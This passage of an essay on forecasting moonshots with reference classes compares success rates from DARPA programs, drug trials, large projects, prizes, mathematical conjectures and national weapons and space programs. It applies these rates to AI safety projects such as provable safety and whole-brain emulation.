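Where nobody has tracked a cohort of programs, the forecaster has to search for the cancelled ones. They are likely to appear in budget requests that are not repeated the following year, calls for proposals with no later announcement of a winner, and audit reports. For example, a historian who used only ARIA's list of grants would miss its cancelled machine-learning competition.

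The forecaster should then fix the inclusion rules before looking at any outcomes. For a broad class of technical moonshots, the rules might be:

- A government, foundation or company publicly committed at least $50 million, in today's money, to one technical goal.
- Nobody had achieved that goal when the program began.
- Work began between 1950 and 2005, so every program has had at least twenty years.
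- Success means reaching the original goal within twenty years of starting.
- Cancelled, merged and renamed programs stay on the list, and each counts once.

Without the twenty-year limit, a program that is still running could miss its goal for fifty years and never count as a failure. The other thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so the forecaster should repeat the count with $20 million and $200 million and see whether the rate changes much. These rules exclude the Manhattan Project, which began in 1942. Moving the start date back to 1940 to include it would be choosing cases by their outcomes.

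No set of rules produces a single correct class, so the forecaster should use several and publish the success rate for each. Suppose four classes have success rates of 60, 35, 15 and 5 percent. Their average is 29 percent, but a reader who sees only the average won't learn that the answer depends heavily on the class. Averages are also easy to manipulate. Adding two more classes of verified software, each at 60 percent, would raise the average to 39 percent, though the new classes might contain mostly the same projects as the first class.

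### How a motivated forecaster chooses

An optimist who wants funding for provable safety would probably start with verified software. The projects that come to mind are the ones that produced a working system, and the optimist can justify choosing them by pointing out that they use the same mathematics as provable safety. If somebody mentions a cancelled project, the optimist can say it never had a fair chance. A pessimist who wants the money spent elsewhere would start with grand promises in AI, judge each against its most extravagant press release and count anything unfinished as a failure. Both can defend their reference class as relevant, because provable safety belongs to both classes.

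The optimist and the pessimist can agree on a single list of programs and still calculate different success rates. Suppose their list has 40 programs, of which 8 reached their original goals, 6 reached only a weaker, revised goal, 12 failed, 10 were cancelled early and 4 are still running. The optimist counts revised goals as successes and leaves out the cancelled and unfinished programs, which gives 14 out of 26, or 54 percent. The pessimist counts only original goals and includes all the programs, which gives 8 out of 40, or 20 percent.

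City railway planners have a similar incentive. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* says that cities compete for national funds by presenting low costs and high benefits, so no city gains by correcting its own forecast unless the others do too. Flyvbjerg recommends independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts. He would let managers assume a smaller overrun than their reference class suggests only with evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues on the earlier projects did. A moonshot team that claims to be better than its predecessors should have to meet the same standard.

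A reader can often catch a motivated choice of reference class by asking for the inclusion rule, stated without naming any program, and then looking for other programs that fit it. The optimist's rule, "projects that use machine-checked proof", also covers every proof effort that a company abandoned halfway. The pessimist's rule, "ambitious promises about AI", also covers promises that researchers kept, including some that sceptics called impossible. If either then wants to change the rule, the reader should ask what is wrong with the new cases apart from their outcomes. Better still, the two could exchange rules before anyone counts, and each search for cases that fit the other's.

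## Success rates where every attempt was counted

Few histories of research count every attempt, but some come close. The most useful one for moonshots is a study of DARPA by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a nonprofit research group in Virginia. The institute calculated a transition rate for a single year's programs, fourteen years before GAO's auditors failed to find a reliable rate for the agency.

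*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) explains that the institute first searched documents and interviewed staff to list the products that had passed from DARPA to the armed services. The list had 124 unclassified entries covering forty years, but it contained no failures, so it couldn't be used to calculate a success rate. The team therefore tried to follow everything DARPA had started in fiscal 1991.

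### DARPA's programs of 1991

Earlier records suggested that a technology takes five to twenty years to get from DARPA into military equipment. By 2001 many of the 1991 programs had finished, and the team could still find people who had run them. It identified new programs from the director's statements, published requests for proposals and a printout of budgets for every program active between 1989 and 1992. It then interviewed managers and followed up the contractors and military partners they suggested. The team found 18 programs this way and deliberately left out only one, a counter-drugs program that soon moved to the Justice Department, though it admitted it might have missed others.

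A program counted as a success if its product went into equipment in service, or into a major system that the military was still developing. Twelve of the 18 programs (67 percent) succeeded, while the team had expected about 25 percent. The team also graded the impact of each success. "Significant" meant only that the program had met the standard for success, "very significant" meant that the product's use was widespread or important, and "disruptive" meant that the product had dramatically changed how one of the armed services operates.

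| Type of program | Begun | Made the transition | Rate | Rated very significant | Rated disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Consortium | 4 | 3 | 75% | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 9 | 5 | 56% | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 67% | 4 | 0 |

An insertion program tries to get existing technology into equipment sooner. In a consortium, DARPA shares the costs and risks with companies and universities. The nine programs of these two types had a combined success rate of 78 percent. Alignment moonshots have no finished technology to insert, and few have commercial partners paying half the cost, so the 56 percent rate for the other nine programs is a better guide.

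Even those nine include some easy successes. One was ceramic armour, which DARPA developed and fielded within 90 days of a request from the Secretary of Defense. Another was SPEAKeasy, a military radio program that DARPA ended two and a half years early with no sponsor ready to take over. Its manager found a sponsor by chance, and its design went into a radio system for all the services. The scoring was also generous to some insertion programs. One funded 14 projects to put advanced ceramics into engines, bearings and other parts, and it counts as one success even though only three of the projects had been fielded by 2001.

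The six failures had little in common. One program cut the price of diamond for cooling electronics from $1,000 a carat to less than $1, but the military would have had to redesign its systems to use it. A memory-chip consortium passed its technology to commercial manufacturers but not to the armed services. A study of laser verification at four national laboratories usefully showed that the idea wouldn't work, but still counted as a failure by this test. Navy researchers were still working on the product of another program, in vacuum electronics. Excluding that program would raise the success rate to 71 percent.

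DARPA had funded five of the six failures as early-stage research. Richardson adds that three of the six had no clear objective, no plan for reaching a user, and little interest from the military services. A forecaster could have noticed all of this at the start.

DARPA paid for the study, and the institute called the agency's record "impressive", which is a reason for caution. But the team published its list of programs with the outcome of each, so a sceptic can rescore them. How thoroughly the team searched probably affected the success rate more than any bias did. After finishing the 1991 cohort, the team checked its earlier list of successes from the 1990s and found only half of the cohort's successes on it. A forecaster relying on that list would have counted 6 successes out of 18, or 33 percent.

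So survivorship bias can also make a success rate look too low. DARPA's successes were as easy to forget as its failures, because companies took over the products and seldom credited the agency, and its managers left after a few years. The institute had earlier projected a 33 percent success rate for the Technology Reinvestment Project, another DARPA effort. The gap between 33 and 67 percent may reflect how hard people looked for successes as much as the quality of the programs. With only 18 cases, the true rate for programs like these could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 87 percent.

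A moonshot has to achieve much more than getting a component into a radio. The "disruptive" grade is closer to that standard, and none of the 18 programs earned it. The institute gave that grade to six products from DARPA's first forty years: the internet, stealth aircraft, phased-array radar, the computer workstation, networked battle simulators and a long-range army rocket. None were from the 1990s, and the institute suggested that it may take time for a product's disruptive effect to become clear.

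One of the 1991 programs might get a higher grade today. It helped Honeywell develop a tiny laser for sending data through optical fibre, and by 2001 the market for such lasers was worth $10 billion a year. The institute rated it "very significant". The team assigned these grades itself and had no time to ask other people for theirs.

The chance of a disruptive program could also have been above zero, even though none of the 18 was disruptive. If 5 percent of DARPA programs were disruptive, a year with 18 new programs would still produce none about 40 percent of the time. As with the gas-main robot, the success rate depends on what counts as success. Of the 18 programs, 67 percent led to some transition, 22 percent to a very significant one, and none to a disruptive one.

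### Why a late start raises the rate

To judge whether 67 percent was good, Richardson used a 1997 industry study by Stevens and Burley, who had estimated a new commercial product's chance of success from each stage of its development.

| Stage reached | Chance of commercial success |
|---|---|
| Raw idea | 0.03% |
| Idea | 0.3% |
| Small project | 0.83% |
| Significant development | 11% |
| Major development | 25% |
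| Launch | 59% |

The institute placed DARPA's programs between significant and major developments, so it expected 18 to 25 percent of them to succeed. That comparison makes DARPA look a little better than it should, because its insertion programs started with technology that companies already sold. This puts them closer to the launch stage, where 59 percent succeed. Finding one military customer may also be easier than making a profit.

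The increase down the table comes almost entirely from dropping weak candidates along the way. A company that counts only its launches can report a success rate two thousand times higher than one that counts its raw ideas, even if the two companies develop identical products.

Defense programs show the same effect. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* covers 20 programs for moving technology from military laboratories to users. Most of them work on fairly mature technology. By their own count, on average over 70 percent of their projects made the transition, but most programs didn't check what happened to a technology afterwards. About a quarter of the projects had gone to organizations such as test centres for further development, much like the biofouling project that DARPA and its auditors scored differently. If those projects didn't count as transitions, the rate would be roughly 50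 percent.

GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) reports the auditors' own count of results from a program that pays mostly small companies to finish promising military technology. Of 44 completed projects, 50 percent had reached a user. Eight more had been due to finish by then, so the final rate for all 52 could be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent. GAO thought it was too early to judge the program, but considered mature technology and a committed user among the factors that help.

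The program's technical results were much better than its transition rate. A Defense Department review expected 85 percent of the projects funded in fiscal 2011 to meet at least four-fifths of their technical goals. Between 2011 and 2015, companies submitted more than 11,000 short proposals, and the department expected to award about 435 contracts. If half of those reach users, the success rate is 50 percent for contracts and 2 percent for proposals.

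A forecaster therefore has to know how far along a moonshot is before applying any of these rates. A verified firewall in 2026 is well into development, since working tools and earlier verified systems already exist. An emulation of a particular person is somewhere near the earliest stage in Stevens and Burley's table. Their percentages don't carry over directly, because companies have thousands of cheap raw ideas and governments fund few moonshots, but being at an early stage should lower the estimate considerably.

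### Drugs in human trials

Drug development provides the largest count of attempts with a clear outcome. A candidate drug enters its first human trial, called Phase I, and eventually either a regulator approves it or the company abandons it. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a trade publication article, puts the chance of approval from the start of Phase I at 6.7 percent. The figure comes from an industry database of 10,954 development programs and covers 2014 to 2023. The estimate three years earlier was 7.9 percent.

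A program in this count is one drug for one disease. If a company tests a drug against three cancers and wins approval for one, the database has one success and two failures, although the company has a drug that works. Counting by drug would give a higher rate.

The analysis also covers phase changes within a ten-year window, but *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reports that developing a drug takes more than 13 years on average, so few of these drugs could have gone from discovery to approval in that time. Analysts often get round this by multiplying the success rates of the separate phases. In data on 4,451 drugs from 2003 to 2011, the success rates were 64 percent in Phase I, 32 percent in Phase II, 60 percent in Phase III and 83 percent for the applications that followed, which gives an overall rate of about 10 percent. For drugs that had already reached Phase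 III, the rate was 50 percent, which again shows the effect of a late start.

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from industry-curated databases and might suffer from selection bias. They instead used trial records for more than 21,000 compounds, and in several cases got significantly different results. Even so, the overall failure rate has been broadly stable for decades. Filipova and colleagues collected published estimates going back to 1963 and found that roughly 80 to 91 percent of candidates failed in human trials. They attribute 77 percent of the failures to biological causes that animal tests should have caught. Some of them work for groups that oppose animal testing, which is a reason to be careful with that explanation, but the failure rate agrees with the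 industry's own figures.

Drug development resembles a moonshot in that the developers usually have a plausible theory, good laboratory results and a great deal of money at stake, but most candidates fail. It differs in that a company can test dozens of candidates by a routine procedure and expects most of them to fail.

### Large projects

Flyvbjerg's field has the harshest-looking numbers. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), Alexander Budzier of Oxford, who has written with Flyvbjerg, gives the results for more than 22,000 investment projects:

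- 50 percent came in on budget or better.
- 8 percent met both budget and schedule.
- 0.5 percent met budget and schedule and delivered the promised benefits.

Flyvbjerg's own database gives nearly the same figures. It holds more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* His co-author Dan Gardner, in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), gives the first two results as just under half and about 8.5 percent.

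The last figure, 0.5 percent, is the weakest. It implies that of every sixteen projects that met their budget and schedule, only one also delivered its benefits. Benefits are hard to measure, and many owners never try. Conversable Economist's *infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) notes that some studies in a related set of Flyvbjerg's data didn't cover both costs and benefits, so the 0.5 percent may be based on far fewer than 22,000 projects. In the same related data, types of project with large cost overruns also tend to have large benefit shortfalls, so a project that does badly on one measure can't be expected to make up for it on another.

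These rates measure whether projects went as planned, but someone forecasting a moonshot usually wants to know whether it will work. The James Webb Space Telescope works, and the Sydney Opera House is a great success, but neither would be among the 0.5 percent, because the telescope went 450 percent over budget and the opera house was late and absurdly expensive. The database also probably includes few abandoned projects, like the set of rail projects behind the Edinburgh tram forecast.

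The schedule figure is the one to keep. If only 8 percent of projects meet both budget and schedule, when most of them use technology that somebody has built before, then a program that must deliver before powerful AI arrives should expect to be late. Budzier's research also bears out Flyvbjerg's complaint about "unique" projects, since he found that label to be the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout. (He also runs a firm that advises large projects on planning, which he recommends doing more of.)

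### Prizes and grand challenges

A prize competition has a written target, a judge and a deadline, so it is easy to score. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set out, and none made it eight miles. In October 2005 DARPA held a second race for $2 million. Five of the 23 finalists finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit.

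The success rate depends on what the forecaster counts. Five of the 38 vehicles finished, or 13 percent, but one of the two races produced a winner, and DARPA reached its single goal. The goal is the right unit for estimating whether a field will solve a problem, while the vehicle is the right unit for deciding whether to fund a particular team. Timing also matters, because anyone judging the field in the summer of 2004, after the first race ended without a winner, would have concluded too early that it had failed.

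Two other prizes ended without a winner. The Google Lunar XPRIZE, announced in 2007, offered $20 million to the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. The organizers extended the deadline several times before closing the competition in 2018. The Archon Genomics XPRIZE, announced in 2006, offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes quickly, cheaply and accurately. Its organizers cancelled it in 2013 because companies were already cutting the cost of sequencing without it. Archon failed if success requires a winner, but most of the technology it was meant to encourage was developed anyway.

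These three competitions are famous, so a success rate calculated from them would have the selection bias that a cohort avoids. The first 43 grants in the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges in Global Health are a better-defined group, because the foundation announced them together in 2005. But each grant had its own goal, from vaccines that need no refrigeration to more nutritious crops. To calculate a rate, somebody would have to follow every grant to its outcome, as the Potomac Institute did with DARPA's programs.

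### Open problems in mathematics

Provable safety may need new mathematics as well as engineering, so the time mathematicians take to settle open problems is another possible guide. In 2014, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the time to resolution fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which she rounds to about 100.

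A simple success rate would be misleading because it would count open conjectures as failures. The group instead used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each age, it finds the share of conjectures still open and under observation that were not resolved at that age. It then multiplies these shares together to estimate how many conjectures stay open past a given age. A conjecture posed in 1990 and still open in 2020 counts as unresolved for thirty years and then leaves the calculation. The same method would suit research programs that are still running.

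With a half-life of 117 years, the chance that somebody resolves a conjecture within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/117),

which is about 11 percent for twenty years and 26 percent for fifty. A resolution can also be a disproof, so the chance of getting the answer one hoped for is lower.

This list isn't a true cohort. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short, and that very hard conjectures may become famous for being hard, which would make it too long. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

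The half-life also describes mathematicians working without modern AI, which has since begun to resolve open problems quickly. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Ernest Ryu describes using ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization method in a few days. Four mathematicians also tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems and, unusually, reported every attempt. The system slightly improved on the best known result in 23 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. Terence Tao, one of the four, described AI's results in general as scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures". A forecaster should expect the mathematical parts of provable safety to go faster than the old half-life implies, but should not assume the same for its world models or for brain scanning.

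### The counts compared

The rates below run from zero to over 70 percent, mostly because the people counting started at different points and set different standards. The modest claim about a verified firewall is closest to DARPA's ordinary 1991 programs and the Rapid Innovation projects, which both suggest roughly even odds before adjusting for the firewall's particular difficulties. The gatekeeper and the human upload belong with the disruptive programs and the drug candidates. Those rows don't rule out success, but they don't support a starting estimate of 50 percent.

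| Class | Count | Rate | Definition of success | Closeness to a moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA programs begun in 1991 | 18 | 67% | Product entered a fielded system or a major one in development | Moderate: similar agency, much lower bar |
| The same, without insertion and consortium programs | 9 | 56% | As above | Moderate: more early research |
| DARPA programs begun in 1991, higher bar | 18 | 0% | Product changed how a service operates | Fairly high, but the sample is tiny |
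| Defense programs for moving technology to users | 20 programs | Over 70% | Project made a transition, as the programs reported it | Low: mostly mature technology |
| Rapid Innovation projects | 44 | 50% | Technology reached a military user | Low: small projects near completion |
| Drug programs from Phase I | 10,954 | 6.7% | Approval for one disease | Moderate: uncertain science, but routine testing |
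| Large investment projects | Over 22,000 | 8% | Met budget and schedule | Low on technology, useful for delays |
| The same, higher bar | Unclear | 0.5% | Also delivered the promised benefits | Low: excludes many valuable projects |
| Vehicles in DARPA's 2004 and 2005 races | 38 | 13% | Finished the course | Moderate: new technology, narrow goal |
| Conjectures listed on Wikipedia | Not stated | 11% in 20 years | Somebody proved or disproved it | Moderate for the mathematics only |
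| Problems given to AlphaEvolve | 67 | 34% | Improved on the best known result | Low: small gains on well-defined problems |

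## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and national programs that failed

None of those counts includes the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. Yet people usually name these programs when they call for a new one. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) noted that almost every week somebody wanted a "new Manhattan Project", for causes as varied as cancer, fusion power and nutritional supplements. To get a probability from such a famous case, a forecaster has to count it alongside the other attempts at the same goal.

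### How the Manhattan Project worked

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. Within months, physicists had shown that each split releases more neutrons, which might split further atoms in a chain reaction. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb made from uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. In 1941 chemists in California made plutonium, a new element that could also sustain a chain reaction. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction. Two weeks later Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt his guess that a full effort to build the bomb would cost $400 million.

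Physicists had established the central principle before the government spent most of the money, but they knew much less about how to turn it into a weapon. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, recalled in his memoir that the most reliable estimates of how much material a bomb needed varied by a factor of a hundred. He also wrote, in a passage Winter quotes in a blog post on management, that the project always assumed success "long before there was any real basis for the assumption".

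Making the fissile material was the hardest job. Uranium-235 is less than 1 percent of natural uranium and behaves the same way chemically as the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower mass. They could spin the uranium in centrifuges, push it as a gas through a very fine barrier, or bend a beam of charged atoms with magnets. Plutonium had to come from reactors, which could use either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. Groves wrote that the prevailing opinion was that these five methods had equal chances of success. The project began work on all five, then dropped the weaker ones or gave them lower priority as results came in.

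Trying several methods at once can greatly improve the odds. If each of the five had a 30 percent chance of working, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would work was

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 percent.

But whichever method produced the material, a bomb also needed a design that would explode. If the design had an 80 percent chance of working, the overall chance of success would fall to 67 percent, and adding more production methods could never raise it above 80 percent. These inputs are invented. In practice the methods also complemented each other. By 1945 the project was partly enriching uranium in one plant and finishing the enrichment in another.

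The shared step nearly failed in 1944. The simplest bomb design is a gun that fires one piece of material into another, and Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, had planned to use it for both uranium and plutonium. That spring its scientists found that plutonium from reactors contained too much of an isotope that splits spontaneously. Stray neutrons from that isotope would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. In July the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, gave up on the plutonium gun and reorganized the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. A small group had been studying implosion since 1943, so he had an alternative. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945.

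By then the project had cost about $2 billion, five times Bush's guess. Wellerstein puts its peak workforce at around 125,000 people in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans. The factories at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the plutonium and uranium, accounted for about 80 percent of the cost, and Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent. Some of the scientists had badly underestimated the industrial work. They told Groves they could design and build the plutonium plant themselves with fifty to a hundred junior engineers and draftsmen, but its construction workforce reached 45,000.

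Those figures are part of Wellerstein's case against using the project as a general model for applied science. Most of the work was engineering and construction, although people who invoke the project usually have a great scientific effort in mind. He also objects to its secrecy, which kept Congress from questioning the spending, hid the cost overruns and left the decisions about using the bomb to fewer than a dozen people, but failed to keep out Soviet spies. He thinks only a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb would justify another such project, and people who want one for AI alignment could claim that they face such a threat. Most of these objections concern whether a government should run a project this way, not whether it would work, but the division of spending does bear on the odds. Money could buy factories quickly once physicists knew what the factories had to do, but it may help much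 less when a program is still looking for its central idea.

The project also does less well on the four tests of success than its reputation suggests. It met its specification and the military used the result, but it went far over budget. It was originally meant to deter Germany, which never committed the resources for a serious production program and surrendered two months before the first bomb test. The project continued with Japan as its target.

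The Manhattan Project was also lucky. A Belgian mining executive, Edgar Sengier, had shipped a large stock of rich uranium ore to New York before the project existed. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, said that without this ore the project would not have had enough uranium to justify the large plants.

### All the states that tried to build a bomb

Political scientists have listed the governments that tried to build nuclear weapons, mainly to study why states want them. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided the path to a weapon into three stages, which let researchers separate governments that only explored the idea from those that pursued it. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans used Singh and Way's list but removed Argentina, which he argues never had a weapons project, added Yugoslavia and Syria, and counted North Korea as a success because it had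 since tested a bomb.

*Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) gives a longer list that includes wartime Germany and Japan, as well as Sweden, Taiwan and Romania. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) gives another, and MIT News reports one by the political scientist Vipin Narang.

| Count | Tried to build weapons | Succeeded | Rate |
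|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way, reconstructed from Hymans's changes | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| Hymans | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Jo and Gartzke, before North Korea's first test | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| Bleek | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Narang, in MIT News | 19 | 10 | 53% |

The researchers largely agree on the successes but disagree about what counts as an attempt. Published summaries of Bleek's paper also differ on how many programs it counts, and a second one gives 16. If every country that explored getting nuclear weapons is counted, the success rate falls to about a third, because Bleek found 31 such countries and Narang found at least 29.

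A forecast based only on the Manhattan Project would overstate both the odds and the speed of success. The project took three years, the fastest on Hymans's list, and the success rate among all the attempts is closer to one in two. By his dates, only three of the 17 programs (18 percent) produced a bomb within five years, those of the United States, the Soviet Union and South Africa. For a moonshot with a deadline, this figure matters more than the 59 percent that eventually succeeded.

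The start and finish of a nuclear weapons program are both hard to date. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers rarely check whether different dates would change their findings. Pakistan began its program in 1972. The program took 15 years if it succeeded in 1987, the first year Jo and Gartzke count Pakistan as a nuclear state, or 26 years if success means the country's first test, in 1998. Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, dates North Korea's first test to 2006, while Hymans uses 2009 because he considers the earlier test a failure.

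The choice of list matters most for the early programs. All seven projects that Hymans dates to before 1970 succeeded. Jo and Gartzke date twelve programs to that period, and only the same seven produced weapons, which lowers the success rate from 100 to 58 percent. The other five were in Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan. A rule that excludes programs because their governments lost interest will exclude mostly failures, though some of these five were small or half-hearted, and a critic could reasonably say they never became real attempts.

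Narang's categories carry a similar risk. He calls six countries "sprinters", meaning large countries that could develop weapons independently and did, so all six succeeded by definition. He also says that only the United States and the Soviet Union really had Manhattan Projects. A forecaster who used those two as the reference class would get a success rate of 100 percent, but from cases that are famous for having worked.

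Later programs did worse, although the technology was older and better known. In Hymans's count, three of the ten projects begun from 1970 onwards had succeeded, with Iran's still undecided when he wrote. Successful projects took about 17 years on average, up from about seven. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling expected that within ten or fifteen years bombs would be fairly easy to build, even for countries with little industry. Hymans blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists. According to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013), he contrasts China, where the program had high priority and Mao left a gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen, free to run it, with Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb and they failed.

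Management probably explains part of the decline, but other governments were also trying to stop the later programs. According to NDU Press (2024), Narang found that ten states tried to build a bomb in secret and only South Africa succeeded. Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007 when, by Narang's account, the Syrian program was within weeks of completion. Such failures are weak evidence of whether a technical problem can be solved. Governments are unlikely to bomb a provable-safety laboratory, so the success rate since 1970 may underestimate an alignment moonshot's chances.

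All these rates are too high in another respect, because after August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and nobody knows that about a gatekeeper AI or a human upload. Jo and Gartzke list five programs that began before then, in Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan. Only the American program had produced a bomb by the end of the war. Britain had joined the American effort, the Soviet Union later succeeded with help from its spies, and Germany and Japan did not come close. These five programs are the closest match to a moonshot in this history, but one success in five cases is so little data that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 72 percent.

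### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade ended. By then the United States had put one astronaut into space, for fifteen minutes. The goal was specific and had a deadline, and anyone with a television could judge whether it had been met. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline. The program cost about $25 billion and employed around 400,000 people at its peak.

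Kennedy's request did not require new physics. Engineers could already calculate the route and had rockets that reached orbit. They still had to build a far larger rocket, learn to dock two spacecraft in space and make a guidance computer small enough to fit on board. They also needed support that would survive setbacks. A fire on the launch pad in January 1967 killed three astronauts and stopped crewed flights for 21 months, but the program kept its funding and its deadline. That support didn't last much longer. NASA's budget had been falling since 1966, and in 1970 the agency cancelled the last three planned landings.

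The Soviet Union also tried to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, though people mention this less often than Apollo. Its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972, and the government then abandoned the program. Soviet engineers had the same physics and an equally clear goal, but they had less money, started later and worked in competing design bureaus. Counting both programs, one of two attempts to land a person on the Moon succeeded.

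### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers. The first four had used vacuum tubes, transistors and successive types of integrated circuit. The fifth would use many processors working in parallel to draw logical inferences from large stores of knowledge. The planners hoped the machines would eventually converse, translate between languages and give expert advice. The government spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million, on the project.

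The researchers did build parallel machines with hundreds of processors, along with the software to run them. But by the time the project ended in 1992, ordinary commercial computers had become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted specialized ones. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The project's goal was partly precise and partly vague. Engineers could measure how many inferences a machine made per second, and they did fairly well on targets of that sort. But nobody could say how many inferences per second would amount to understanding a sentence. The more serious problem was missing science, since the whole plan assumed that fast logical inference would lead to intelligent behaviour. People still wanted intelligent machines after they stopped needing this particular hardware. Computers now translate and converse very well, so the project's goals were achievable, but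 it chose the wrong approach, since these abilities came mostly from neural networks.

Defenders of Japan's Fifth Generation project say it trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists and advanced the study of parallel and logic programming. Both claims are plausible, though the same people would presumably have learned and discovered other things without it.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

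DARPA began its own large program in machine intelligence in 1983, partly in response to Japan's, and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. It chose three military applications to give the research a direction: a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The applications were supposed to create demand for better vision, speech and reasoning software, which would create demand for faster computers.

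Strategic Computing's goal of a self-driving vehicle was clear enough, but the plan set dates for scientific advances that nobody yet knew how to make. The test vehicle could follow roads, but shadows and changes in the light could confuse its vision system. DARPA had already begun cutting AI funding when it stopped work on the vehicle at the end of the 1980s. What remained of the initiative gradually became a high-performance computing program. The armed forces still wanted autonomous vehicles, as DARPA's desert races in 2004 and 2005 showed. Vehicles first finished one of these races 22 years after Strategic Computing began, just outside a twenty-year limit for success.

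Supporters say the 1980s vehicle helped lead to those races. They also cite DART, a planning tool that the military used to schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA has claimed that DART alone repaid thirty years of its spending on AI. If so, the initiative was part of a very profitable line of research, but DARPA wanted the credit and made the estimate itself. DARPA had also set out to build machines that could see, speak and reason, and a scheduling tool falls far short of that goal.

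### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The US Air Force began studying nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946. It wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. In the usual design, a reactor would heat the air passing through a jet engine, instead of burning fuel. Over fifteen years the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission spent about $1 billion.

The basic science for a nuclear-powered aircraft existed. From 1956, engineers in Idaho ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground. A converted bomber, powered by ordinary engines, also made 47 flights with a working reactor on board to test the shielding. The trouble was that enough shielding to protect the crew made the aircraft very heavy, while lighter shielding exposed them to too much radiation. A crash could also have scattered radioactive material over a wide area. The military also kept changing its requirements,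 particularly on whether the aircraft had to fly faster than sound.

The need for a nuclear-powered bomber was disappearing at the same time. Tankers could refuel ordinary bombers in flight, and by 1960 the United States had long-range missiles on land and in submarines. President Kennedy cancelled the program in March 1961, two months before his speech about the Moon, and said that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. No aircraft has flown on nuclear power alone in the United States. The program's defenders point to what it taught engineers about high-temperature materials and to a small reactor at Oak Ridge that ran on molten salt in 1954. Several companies are now developing reactors of that type for electricity. That is a real benefit, but it has taken more than seventy years and is unrelated to the program's goal of building a bomber.

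### Comparing the five programs

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single physical event that would show whether they had succeeded, and both started their most expensive work after scientists had established the central principle. The two computing projects lacked such a principle. Their managers had money for processors and programmers, but no one had worked out how a machine would understand speech or recognize a road. The aircraft project had an established principle but failed because its engineers never solved the weight problem and missiles made the aircraft unnecessary.

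The Manhattan Project lost its original purpose when Germany surrendered, but it continued because the United States was still at war with Japan. It was then only two months from a test, whereas the aircraft program was still years from a useful flight when it lost its purpose. Pursuing parallel routes can't alone explain why the bomb succeeded and the aircraft failed, since the aircraft program also funded two rival engine designs. The aircraft program spent much more slowly, at around $67 million a year against more than $600 million for the bomb. But governments also spend faster on programs that look likely to work, so fast spending may be partly a result of good prospects as well as a cause of success.

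By these comparisons, whole-brain emulation is closer to the computing projects, because nobody yet knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Verified firewalls are closer to Apollo, with known principles and much of the engineering still to do. The full gatekeeper falls between them, because engineers know how to check a proof but not how to write a trustworthy mathematical model of the world it would have to cover. Two successes and three failures, all famous, are too few cases to estimate any of these projects' chances as a percentage.

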